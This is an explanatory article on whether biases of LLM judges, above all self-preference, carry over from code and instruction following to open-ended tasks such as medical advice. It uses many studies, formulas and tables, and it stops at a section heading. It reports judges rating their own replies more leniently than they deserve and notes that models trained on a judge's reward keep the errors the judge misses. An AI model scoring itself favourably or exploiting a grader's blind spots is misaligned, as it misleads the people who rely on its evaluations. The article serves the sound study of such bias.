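# LLM judges on open-ended tasks: do biases found on code and instruction following carry over?

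## What an LLM judge does, and when its verdict can be checked

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of language models. Developers use these judges to rank models on benchmarks and to provide the reward signal for training new ones. Researchers have found that judges often err in consistent directions, and many favour longer answers or answers they wrote themselves. Much of the strongest evidence comes from checkable tasks such as code, where a program can check whether a verdict is right. But people need judges most on open-ended tasks, such as medical advice or essay writing, where there is no single agreed answer and a wrong verdict is harder to catch. A bias measured on one kind of task transfers to another if it appears there with similar size and direction.

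The argument for using a model as a grader is mostly that it saves time and money. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* that human raters are slow and expensive, and that a second group of raters may not reproduce the first group's verdicts. They also warn that the quality of a model's grading is limited by the quality of the model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the health summaries that Google shows above its search results, graded 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for each criterion. A physician who spent one minute on each criterion would need nearly 700 hours.

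### One answer in three formats

IFEval, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, includes a prompt about who built the first artificial ice rink. The reply must give a name, a location and a year in fewer than 487 words. The paper prints a reply that gives the name as John Gamgee, the location as London, England, and the year as 1876. If the prompt also forbade commas, as other prompts in the benchmark do, this reply would meet the content and length requirements but break the comma rule, because it has a comma after "London".

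In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads the ice-rink reply beside another reply and picks the better one. If the other reply has plain "London", the judge should pick that one. For a direct score, the judge reads one reply and returns one number. Many benchmarks use a scale from 1 to 10, while *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked for the fraction of demands met, which is 2/3 for the ice-rink reply. With a rubric, the judge marks each demand separately, and the correct marks for the ice-rink reply are met, met, not met.

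Pairwise verdicts depend on the order of the replies, so Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped and recorded a tie if the winner changed. Direct scores depend on how each judge uses the scale. A rubric avoids both problems, but somebody has to write the criteria. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). A reply loses points for meeting some of these criteria. A criterion can also be vague. If the ice-rink prompt had also asked for a funny tone, a judge would give a verdict on the tone in all three formats, but no program could check it.

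### Random error and bias

Run twice on the same reply, a judge may give two different verdicts. Errors of this sort fall in both directions and largely cancel over many items. A bias is an error with a direction, and more items only measure the distorted figure more precisely. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put this into a formula. They write the score that judge $\ell$ gives to a model's $j$-th reply to question $i$ as

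$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average score under a whole panel of judges, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the question, $\beta_{ij}$ is the luck of that particular reply, $\gamma_\ell$ is the judge's constant offset from the panel, and $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$ is whatever remains. With $n$ questions, $m$ replies to each, and $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $K_{tot}$, the average score has variance

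$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{tot}-K}{K_{tot}-1}$$

Every term except the last shrinks as $n$ grows. The last is the judges' offset, which shrinks only with more judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn chat questions scored from 1 to 10, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself 8.02 (95% confidence interval about ±0.15), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 5.99 (about ±0.23). A longer benchmark would narrow those intervals but not the two-point gap between the judges.

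If one judge grades every model and shifts all their scores by the same amount, the ranking does not change. The ranking can be wrong when the judge's errors differ between systems, which is why *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) treats that case separately. Suppose two systems each actually pass 60 of 100 tasks. The judge recognises every pass, but it also passes 10% of the first system's failures and 30% of the second's. It then scores them 64 and 72, so the second system looks eight points better even though the two perform equally well.

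Qwen may have made an error of this kind on MT-Bench. It ranked itself tied for first among five models, while each of the other four judges ranked it last. This is consistent with self-preference, as Zhu and colleagues say. But Qwen gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may simply have been barely able to tell good replies from bad ones. Their formula cannot show which explanation is right, because it measures each judge against the panel rather than the truth, and any bias the whole panel shares is absorbed into $\mu$.

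### Five biases and how to detect them

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, catalogued twelve biases and illustrated most of them with one toy question, whether 3.8 or 3.11 is the larger number. Five of the twelve matter most for transfer:

- Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, so that swapping the two answers changes the winner.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing.
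- Authority bias is a tendency to believe a claim because of the expert or source attached to it, such as an invented textbook reference in support of 3.11.
- Majority-opinion bias, which the literature calls bandwagon bias, is a tendency to side with a reported majority, as when the prompt states that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer.
- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than output of equal quality from other models.

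*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still uses nine of these twelve definitions, with the same data and metrics, to test newer kinds of judge.

Ye and colleagues detect a bias by changing one feature that should not matter (a cue) and comparing the verdicts before and after. If the original prompt is $P$ and the altered one is $\hat{P}$, an unbiased judge gives the same verdict on both. The method is cheap because it needs no human labels. It assumes that the alteration does not change the answer's quality, and here a language model made many of the alterations. Random error can also change a verdict, so the rate of changes is hard to interpret without knowing how often the verdict changes when the same unaltered prompt is repeated.

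Measuring self-preference takes more than this, because a judge may prefer its own answer for the good reason that it is better. Pombal and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that a reply failed. The overestimation rate is the share of those criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met. They divide the judge's rate on its own replies by its average rate on replies from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of the failed criteria in its own replies and 20% in other models' replies has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes 30% in all replies is lenient, but its ratio is 1, so it shows no self-preference. The calculation requires a reference verdict, to be compared with the judge's, that establishes which criteria each reply really failed.

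### Where the reference verdict comes from

For code, the reference is usually a set of hidden unit tests, which run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Pombal and colleagues used 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that draws on programming contests, and turned 5,685 tests into criteria. According to *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), contest organisers design such tests to catch wrong solutions, which makes them stricter than most.

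Tests can still give wrong results. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark of Python tasks and regraded the same stored programs with the repaired tests. The verdict changed for 170 of 1,890 programs (9.0%). Because 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, the overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. Scoring a judge against the old tests would have counted some of its correct verdicts as errors.

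Where it is possible to write a program that checks the result, the program is a better reference than an LLM judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 tasks in which a model operates desktop software. The hard-coded checker matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the LLM judge matched it on 95. The checker reads the exact state of the application, but the judge has to infer it from screenshots.

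In instruction following, the reference is a simpler program. IFEval has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction, such as "no commas", that a few lines of code can verify. These checks can still reject a correct reply. For example, one instruction requires an email to end with the sentence "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may comply but put the sentence in bold, and the added asterisks then prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a looser score, which strips formatting and drops the first or last line before checking again. They note that this can also pass replies that break the instruction, such as one that exceeds its word limit only until its first line is removed.

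No such program exists for medical advice. For part of HealthBench, the reference is a physician's mark. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Typically, two physicians marked each case, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, a judge that agrees with one physician contradicts another, and there is no further fact available to settle which physician was right.

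The physicians' marks cover only 34 criteria that recur across conversations. Pombal and colleagues had no human marks for the full benchmark, so they used the majority vote of five models, each from a different family. A vote removes errors only to the extent that the voters err independently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this on juries of similar judges. Forecasts that assumed independence typically missed the jury's real accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, while forecasts that allowed for shared errors missed it by less than one. Models from five different families probably share fewer errors than such a jury, but their errors aren't fully independent either, since, as Pombal and colleagues point out, models often learn from similar data or from one another's output.

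A failed unit test, then, is strong evidence about the program. An outvoted judge has only disagreed with other models.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes these differences by dividing tasks into crisp and fuzzy. The paper's argument is about handing AI safety research to AI systems, but the distinction applies to grading in general. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear evaluation criteria. Success is verifiable, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is also systematically flawed.

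Recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people can supervise it easily. Bowkis and colleagues say the same is true of most writing. Deciding what a research paper implies is harder to supervise, and they give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying aether without supporting evidence.

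A judge's verdict can be checked against a program's verdict on a crisp task, and against the verdicts of a few human raters on an easy fuzzy task. On a hard-to-supervise task, the human labels are themselves biased, so a judge that agrees with them perfectly may have copied that bias.

Often, a program can check some parts of a task while other parts require judgment. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for models that browse the web, uses programs to grade the goals they can check and an LLM judge for the two subjective goals. Letting models decide which goals are checkable seems risky. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models agreed almost perfectly on which properties were clearly checkable or clearly not, but that their agreement collapsed on the properties in between.

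### Subjective, hard to verify, high-stakes

People often use these three words for the same tasks, but each property can occur alone. A verdict is subjective if it properly depends on who gives it. For example, one IFEval task is to come up with a funny name for a new time zone, and one model's answer was "Timey-Wimey 5:28". A reader knows at once whether the name amuses them, and their verdict has no important consequences.

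A verdict is hard to verify if it is right or wrong regardless of who gives it, but finding out which is difficult. For example, a contest program either works on every legal input or it doesn't, but bugs can be hard to find. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 20,375 accepted programs from the contest site AtCoder and found that some had bugs the official tests had missed. Missing such a bug mostly affects a contestant's rating.

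A verdict is high-stakes if an error would have serious consequences, but it can still be easy to check. Suppose a hospital moves its prescription records to a new database and wants to know whether every row arrived. Lost rows could hurt patients, but counting the rows answers the question. Even then, the judge can be biased. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed that all 200 rows of a test database had arrived but still failed the run because a false note from an "expert" had cast doubt on it.

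Medical advice often has all three properties. If a judge behaves differently on HealthBench than on code, the benchmark scores alone don't show which property causes the difference.

### Three versions of the transfer question

A bias can carry over from one task to another in three senses. The first is that it also exists on the new task, which gives an evaluator reason to test for it there. The second is that it is about as large, which an evaluator has to know before using a correction measured on code to adjust scores for medical advice. The third is that the judges most biased on one task are also the most biased on the other, which anyone who picks a judge by its record on a coding benchmark assumes. There is some initial reason to expect the third, because *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the direction of a judge's bias depends more on the choice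 of model than on the prompt or the rating scale.

A bias can carry over in some respects and not others. Average bias could be identical on two tasks while the ranking of judges changes, or every judge's bias could halve while the ranking stays the same. In the data of Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5's self-preference ratio is about 20 on code and 1.5 on medical advice, so the bias exists on both tasks but its size does not carry over. Some of that difference may come from the references. Unit tests determined which criteria had failed on code, while the panel of five models did so on medical advice. That panel included GPT-oss-120B, which is related to GPT-5, and Pombal and colleagues expect a panel that includes the judges' own families to make self-preference look smaller than it is.

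## Why open-ended tasks might be harder to judge

If judges do worse on open-ended tasks, as many people expect, GPT-5's lower self-preference on medical advice is surprising. There are four main arguments for expecting this. A judge has no correct answer to work out or compare with. The better of two answers may be only slightly better, so irrelevant cues can sway the judge. The criteria are often vague, so the judge fills them in with its own taste. And errors go unnoticed because nothing later contradicts them. This last argument explains why people might miss a judge's errors, but it does not by itself imply that the judge makes more of them.

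### Judging with and without a reference answer

A judge that grades an arithmetic solution can solve the problem itself and compare results, or the evaluator can put the correct answer, called a reference answer, in the prompt. (This differs from a reference verdict, which the evaluator withholds from the judge and uses to check its grading.) An essay on the causes of a war has no single correct version that could serve as a reference answer.

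In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges depend on a reference answer. They used 200 questions with definite answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 of them, and the other 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, and the researchers collected three human marks for each of the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer, or with a human-written one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human marks when it had to pick the correct response out of two. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two markers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

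| Questions that GPT-4o itself had answered | No reference | Its own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged responses well mainly on questions it could answer itself. On the other questions, giving it its own answer made its judgments worse, presumably because it was comparing the responses with a wrong answer. Giving it a human's answer restored most of the agreement.

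The reference has to be correct, but a human doesn't have to write it. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges reached a kappa of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that people had verified. When given references that people had edited to be wrong, they reached only 0.21, well below the 0.46 they reached with no reference. Wrong references are a practical danger, since Krumdick and colleagues found 15 wrong or badly reasoned answers among the GPT-4 references that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 maths and reasoning questions.

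A much newer judge shows the same dependence. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 4,530 answers to questions about published solar-cell measurements. They could compute every correct answer from a database of 45,441 device records. Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.98 when its prompt included the computed answer and 0.56 when it didn't. Adding the passages that the answering system had retrieved raised the lower figure only to 0.58, since the median of a figure across hundreds of papers can't be calculated from eight passages. On questions that compared two materials or asked about a trend over time, its unaided verdicts were no better than chance.

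Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, ran similar experiments in three languages and found that judges tend to credit wrong answers without a reference answer. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human marks. Judges are not always too generous, though. Without the computed answer, Opus 5.5 accepted 11% of the wrong solar-cell answers and rejected 31% of the correct ones.

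All of these experiments take the answer away from a task that has one. That is different from a task that never had one, where a reference is only one acceptable answer among many and can mislead the judge:

- Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped.
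- *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that a small judge, Kev-4B, was right on 28% of items about following precise instructions when it had a reference answer, and on 50% when it had a checklist.
- *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators considered factually correct but that the reference answers did not cover. Judges with only the references gave them average scores of about 0.3. Judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

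How closely an LLM judge follows a reference seems to depend on its prior knowledge. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the values that a model passes to a software tool. When only the reference value was changed from right to wrong, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points on two benchmarks. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges grading answers to factual questions tend to rely on their own knowledge over a reference that contradicts it. One possible explanation is that a judge has prior knowledge of well-known facts but not of the correct value in a particular tool call. If so, a judge with no firm standard for what makes a good essay may follow a sample essay too closely.

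### Small quality gaps and misleading cues

Suppose that a judge compares two answers by perceiving the difference in their quality, with some random noise, and that a cue such as length pushes its verdict towards one of them. The chance that it picks the better answer is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{g + c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $g$ is the quality gap, $c$ is the effect of the cue (negative if it favours the worse answer), $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Let the noise be 1 and let the cue push with a strength of 0.5 against the better answer.

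| Quality gap | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 61.8% | 42.1% | 19.7 |

The bias is equally strong in both rows, but it lowers accuracy more than four times as much when the gap is small. In the second row, the judge is less accurate than chance. Averaging four runs with independent noise halves the noise but lowers accuracy in that row further, from 42.1% to 34.5%, because the average converges on the wrong answer.

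So even if a bias is equally strong on code and essays, it can reverse a very different share of verdicts on each. The share measured on code is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share on essays.

The argument depends on gaps in quality between responses being smaller on open-ended tasks. This is plausible because a buggy program fails, while two competent essays may differ only slightly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) offers some support. Its twelve judges rated single responses without a reference, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which hid differences between the responses. But some essays are obviously terrible, and a program that fails on one rare input can look almost identical to a correct one.

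A strong objection is that a judge that can't solve a hard coding problem also detects almost no gap between a working program and a broken one, however large the real gap is. The $g$ in the formula therefore has to be the gap the judge detects. The judge's ability to tell the answers apart may then be what matters, not whether the task is subjective.

The evidence fits the objection well. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave 11 models pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The models that solved more of the tasks also picked the correct answer more often, with a correlation of 0.80 in maths, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 on code. GPT-4o, when unaided, also judged answers poorly on questions it could not answer itself, which fits the objection because all of those questions had definite answers.

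The objection seems right about cues, but the two kinds of task still differ. A more capable model will find more of the bugs in a program, because whether a program has a bug is a matter of fact. It is less clear that capability helps when people disagree about which essay is better.

### Criteria that the task leaves open

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports the marks for one essay from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, and three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 explained that the candidate had reached an acceptable conclusion but left out Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. All three LLM judges noticed the same omission but still classed the reasoning as acceptable. They disagreed with the harshest examiner about how heavily to penalize the omission.

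When the instructions don't settle such a question, the judge has to decide how much weight to give each criterion. It will probably use similar weights for every answer, so the resulting error is a bias. The close agreement among the three LLM judges doesn't prove that their weights were right, because they may share tendencies from training.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, show how far judges' standards can differ. Five LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays on topics such as the debate between Kuhn and Popper. The human markers gave an average of 66 out of 100, and the LLM judges gave 52. A judge's typical error ranged from 9.6 marks for Grok 4.1 to 25.1 for Gemini 3 Pro.

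Guidance about what an essay might include barely changed the judges' average mark. Examples of marked scripts brought it to 64 and cut the typical error to between 3.0 and 5.9 marks, but the judges' ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. The examples had shown the judges where marks usually fall, and a judge can get close to most marks by staying near the average.

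The same study also found that judges can agree closely with humans when the criteria are vague. Its judges marked 1,400 scientific plots using only a general quality scale from 0 to 5, with no specific mark scheme, and their rankings had a correlation above 0.83 with human rankings. People and models may largely agree on what a clear, correct plot looks like. The judges also had the advantage of seeing the notebook that led up to each plot.

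### Errors that nothing contradicts

If a judge approves a broken program, somebody will probably find out when the program fails, but if it prefers the worse of two essays, nothing may ever reveal the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about science, saying that repeated testing corrects mistakes well in physics but less well in psychology, because psychological hypotheses are harder to verify.

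They also argue that training makes the remaining errors harder to find. A model that learns from human approval stops making the errors that reviewers notice but keeps making those they miss. If an LLM judge provides the reward instead, the model should keep making the errors that the judge misses.

The solar-cell study shows that a judge can estimate overall accuracy well while misjudging many individual answers. When Opus 5.5 saw the retrieved passages but not the computed answers, it put the answers' overall accuracy at 20.8%, very close to the true 20.4%. But it had rejected a third of the correct answers, about 310, and accepted about 320 wrong ones, so the two kinds of error cancelled out. Han and colleagues could see this only because they had the database. A much weaker judge, Qwen3-8B, compared the six answering systems without any reference and ranked first a system that was right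 only 4.2% of the time. Without the true scores, they could not have told from the ranking that it was wrong.

A second judge may also miss the mistake, since judges share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on HealthBench cases that one judge got wrong, three others repeated the error 55.8% of the time. The rate would have been 27.5% if their errors had been independent.

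### The human ceiling

Low agreement with people on an open-ended task may not be the judge's fault. Suppose that raters mark answers as good or bad, and that each rater matches the majority view 75% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both match the majority or both depart from it, which happens with probability

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

A judge that always gave the majority view would agree with any one rater only 75% of the time. No judge could do better, so 75% is the human ceiling. A judge that agrees with individual raters 70% of the time is within five points of that ceiling, and it agrees with the raters more often than they agree with each other. Its score still looks poor beside that of a judge that matches 95% of unit-test results.

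Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 87% if they were equally likely to depart from the majority in every case. The ceiling is lower, possibly as low as 77.5%, if the disagreement is concentrated in a few contentious cases.

The physics essays are an extreme example. The rankings given by any two of the five human markers had an average correlation of only 0.054. If that figure is accurate, a judge that captured everything the markers had in common would still correlate with their average mark at only about 0.47. Given the uncertainty that Yeadon and colleagues report, the true figure could also be zero, in which case no judge could do better than chance. The judges' near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that they are bad at marking essays. On the school and textbook questions in the same study, three human markers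 agreed unanimously 76.7% of the time, and the judges' marks correlated with the majority mark at between 0.72 and 0.85 even without a solution to consult. Part of the difference between the judges' results on the two tasks comes from how much the human markers agreed, which is why some tests use human disagreement as the standard that a judge has to meet.

### What each argument predicts

If open-ended tasks are harder to judge mainly because they lack a correct answer to check against, judges should also do badly on code when they can't solve the problem and have no reference. A correct reference should then prevent most of these errors on code, while a sample answer should help much less on open-ended tasks.

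If small gaps are the main problem, a judge's accuracy without the cue should predict how much the cue lowers it. If a judge is right 61.8% of the time on both a set of coding pairs and a set of essay pairs, the cue in the example above should lower its accuracy to about 42% on both, provided the cue is equally strong relative to the noise. An experimenter can test this without measuring quality directly, by matching the two sets on accuracy and then adding the cue. If accuracy still falls further on the essays, the objection fails, and something about open-ended tasks matters besides how well the judge can tell the answers apart.

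If errors are more likely to go unnoticed on open-ended tasks, people should keep using a biased judge for longer on those tasks, and its errors should come to light mainly when somebody pays for independent expert labels. This argument doesn't predict how large the bias will be. If the human ceiling explains low agreement, then agreement between judges and humans and agreement between pairs of humans should fall by similar amounts on open-ended tasks.

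If judges rely on their own taste when criteria are vague, they should disagree with each other more than when criteria are precise. They should also show stronger self-preference, because a model's own answers are likely to suit its taste. GPT-5's self-preference ratios instead suggest weaker self-preference on vague criteria, but the comparison is weak because the reference verdicts differ.

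## Self-preference on code, instruction following and medical advice

When a judge prefers its own essay to another model's, it is hard to tell whether the judge is biased or correct, because nobody can establish which essay is better. In 2025, Chen and colleagues therefore studied self-preference on maths problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short Python programs, where answers can be checked.

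### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Each of the 11 judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models and saw every pair in both orders. When a strong judge picked its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its pick was usually right, so most of its self-preference was justified. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 97% of these cases and a Llama model of similar size in 95%. On factual questions and code, the two models were right in 81% to 89%.

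Self-preference is undeserved when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other answer is right. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 86% of such pairs on maths and 73% on factual questions, compared with 55% and 52% of all pairs. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to pick their own answer. This trend was weaker on code.

This is the older result, and its 11 judges come from model families released in 2024. Chen and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, but they expected the same patterns on subjective tasks because they thought the causes lay in how a model is built and trained. Their 86% could also occur without self-preference. A judge that gets a problem wrong when solving it will probably make the same mistake when grading, so it may accept the wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

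### Twelve judges on three benchmarks

Pombal and colleagues compared the same judges on checkable and open-ended tasks. Each of 12 models from five families graded the replies of all 12, one criterion at a time, on IFEval, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench. The table gives each judge's self-preference ratio. A ratio of 1 means the judge overrates its own replies no more often than those of models outside its family.

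| Judge | Code | Instruction following | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47* | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.30* | 1.00* |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2.21 | 1.06* | 0.96 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 0.98* | 0.93* |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.71 | 1.15* | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.03* | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12* | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.17 | 1.05* | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.08* | 1.05* | 1.06 |
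| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03* | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97* | 1.03* | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83* | 1.30 | 1.12 |

An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval includes 1. Eight of the 12 judges clearly favoured themselves on code, and six did on medical advice. Another four were clearly harsher on their own medical replies than on those of unrelated models. These four (both Llama models, Qwen 3 4B and Claude 4.5 Haiku) had favoured themselves on code, so the bias reversed direction for a third of the judges.

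Some of these reversals may come from differences in the quality of the replies. A weak model's failures are often so blatant that every judge catches them, including the model itself, which lowers its ratio. When Pombal and colleagues compared Claude 4.5 Haiku only with models that had similar HealthBench scores, its ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, but the Llama models' ratios hardly changed.

The instruction-following figures are the least certain because strong models rarely fail the criteria. GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria on IFEval and, as a judge, wrongly marked seven of them as met. The interval for its ratio runs from 0.48 to 2.53, and the ratio would have been 1.05 if it had wrongly passed five criteria instead of seven.

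The confidence intervals for code are probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual tests, which treats the tests as independent. But GPT-5's 337 failed tests come from far fewer faulty programs, and a judge that misses a bug will tend to get many of that program's tests wrong.

### What a ratio of 20 means

A ratio can be large because a judge makes many errors on its own replies or because it makes very few on other replies. In the table below, the first two rows are hypothetical and the other three show GPT-5's real overestimation rates.

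| Case | Other models' replies | Own replies | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: rare error | 1% | 20% | 20 | 19 |
| Invented: common error | 30% | 46% | 1.5 | 16 |
| GPT-5, code | 1.9% | 38.0% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5, instruction following | 14.9% | 21.9% | 1.47 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5, medical advice | 5.4% | 8.3% | 1.54 | 2.9 |

In the invented cases, one ratio is 13 times the other, yet the judge gives its own replies almost the same amount of extra credit. The ratio is large in the rare-error case only because the denominator is 1%. Ratios of 20 on code and 1.5 on medical advice are therefore not enough to show that self-preference is worse on code.

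GPT-5's real rates do show a larger bias on code, by both difference and ratio. For Gemma 3 4B, the ratio is higher on code (1.54, against 1.16 on medical advice), but the difference is larger on medical advice (7.7 points, against 4.9 on code).

A high error rate also limits how large a ratio can get. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of the criteria that unrelated models had failed. Even if it had passed all of its own failures, its ratio would have been only 1.04.

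A leaderboard reader needs to know how far the bias moves a score, which also depends on how often the model fails. GPT-5 failed about 6% of the tests on code. The published counts imply that its extra leniency towards itself turned roughly 120 of 5,685 tests from fail to pass, which adds about two percentage points to its pass rate. So the ratio of 20 comes with a fairly small change in the score.

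### Score shifts on medical advice

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues directly measured how much each judge shifted each model's score. They subtracted the reference score from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all 12 models. If a judge scored the models 10 points below the reference on average but itself only 6 points below, the shift would be 4 points in its own favor.

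GPT-5 shifted scores in its own favour by 4.6 points out of 100, which could change its rank among the leading models. This is larger than the two points on code, although the calculations differ. The overestimation rate counts only errors in a reply's favour, while the score shift includes errors in both directions. GPT-5 disagreed with the HealthBench reference on 14% of criteria, and the published counts imply that it was harsher than the reference in more than four-fifths of those cases. A judge that is harsh on every model but less harsh on itself gains points without wrongly passing many criteria, so the ratio of 1.54 may miss much of GPT-5's self-preference on medical advice.

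Gemma 3 4B had the largest shift, at nearly 11 points. Lack of skill may explain part of it. Gemma had the lowest accuracy of the 12 judges on HealthBench, and a judge that can barely tell good replies from bad ones will overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. It did underrate GPT-5, the strongest model, by 12.5 points. But lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma overrated the two Llama models, which were even weaker than itself, by less than two points each.

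The HealthBench reference is the majority vote of five models, all of which are also judges under test, so each helps decide what counts as its own error. If one of them wrongly passes its own reply and two others agree, the reference is also a pass and the error isn't counted.

Pombal and colleagues checked how much this matters by leaving each judge's family off the panel. GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while the other ten judges' ratios changed by 0.02 or less. The judges' presence on the panel therefore hides some self-preference in these two GPT models but explains very little of the gap between 20 and 1.5. The check can't remove a preference that all five families share, and it doesn't test whether agreement among judges means they are right.

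### Whether the same judges are most biased on each task

A rank correlation measures whether the judges most biased on code are also the most biased on other tasks. It is 1 if the judges rank in the same order on two benchmarks, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed.

The correlations below are calculated from the figures that Pombal and colleagues published. The first row uses the ratios in the table of judges above.

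| Measure of self-preference | Code and medical advice | Instruction following and medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Published ratio | −0.08 | 0.19 |
| Ratio with the judge's family left off the medical panel | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Difference in percentage points | −0.41 | 0.00 |

None of these correlations is strong, and the one with code changes sign depending on the measure used. The published ratios for the two checkable benchmarks also correlate only weakly with each other, at about 0.25. Transfer is therefore weak even between checkable tasks, not only from checkable to open-ended ones.

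With only 12 judges, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% interval around −0.08 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. The judges also come from five families, so they are not 12 independent cases.

GPT-5 has the highest ratio on all three benchmarks, and without it the correlation between code and medical advice falls to −0.40. A developer could therefore have used the code results to rule out the most biased judge for medical advice, at least by the ratio, but using them to choose among the other 11 would have been no better than picking at random, and perhaps worse. Qwen 3 235B, for example, has the lowest ratio on code and the third highest on medical advice.

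### Which criteria show the most self-preference

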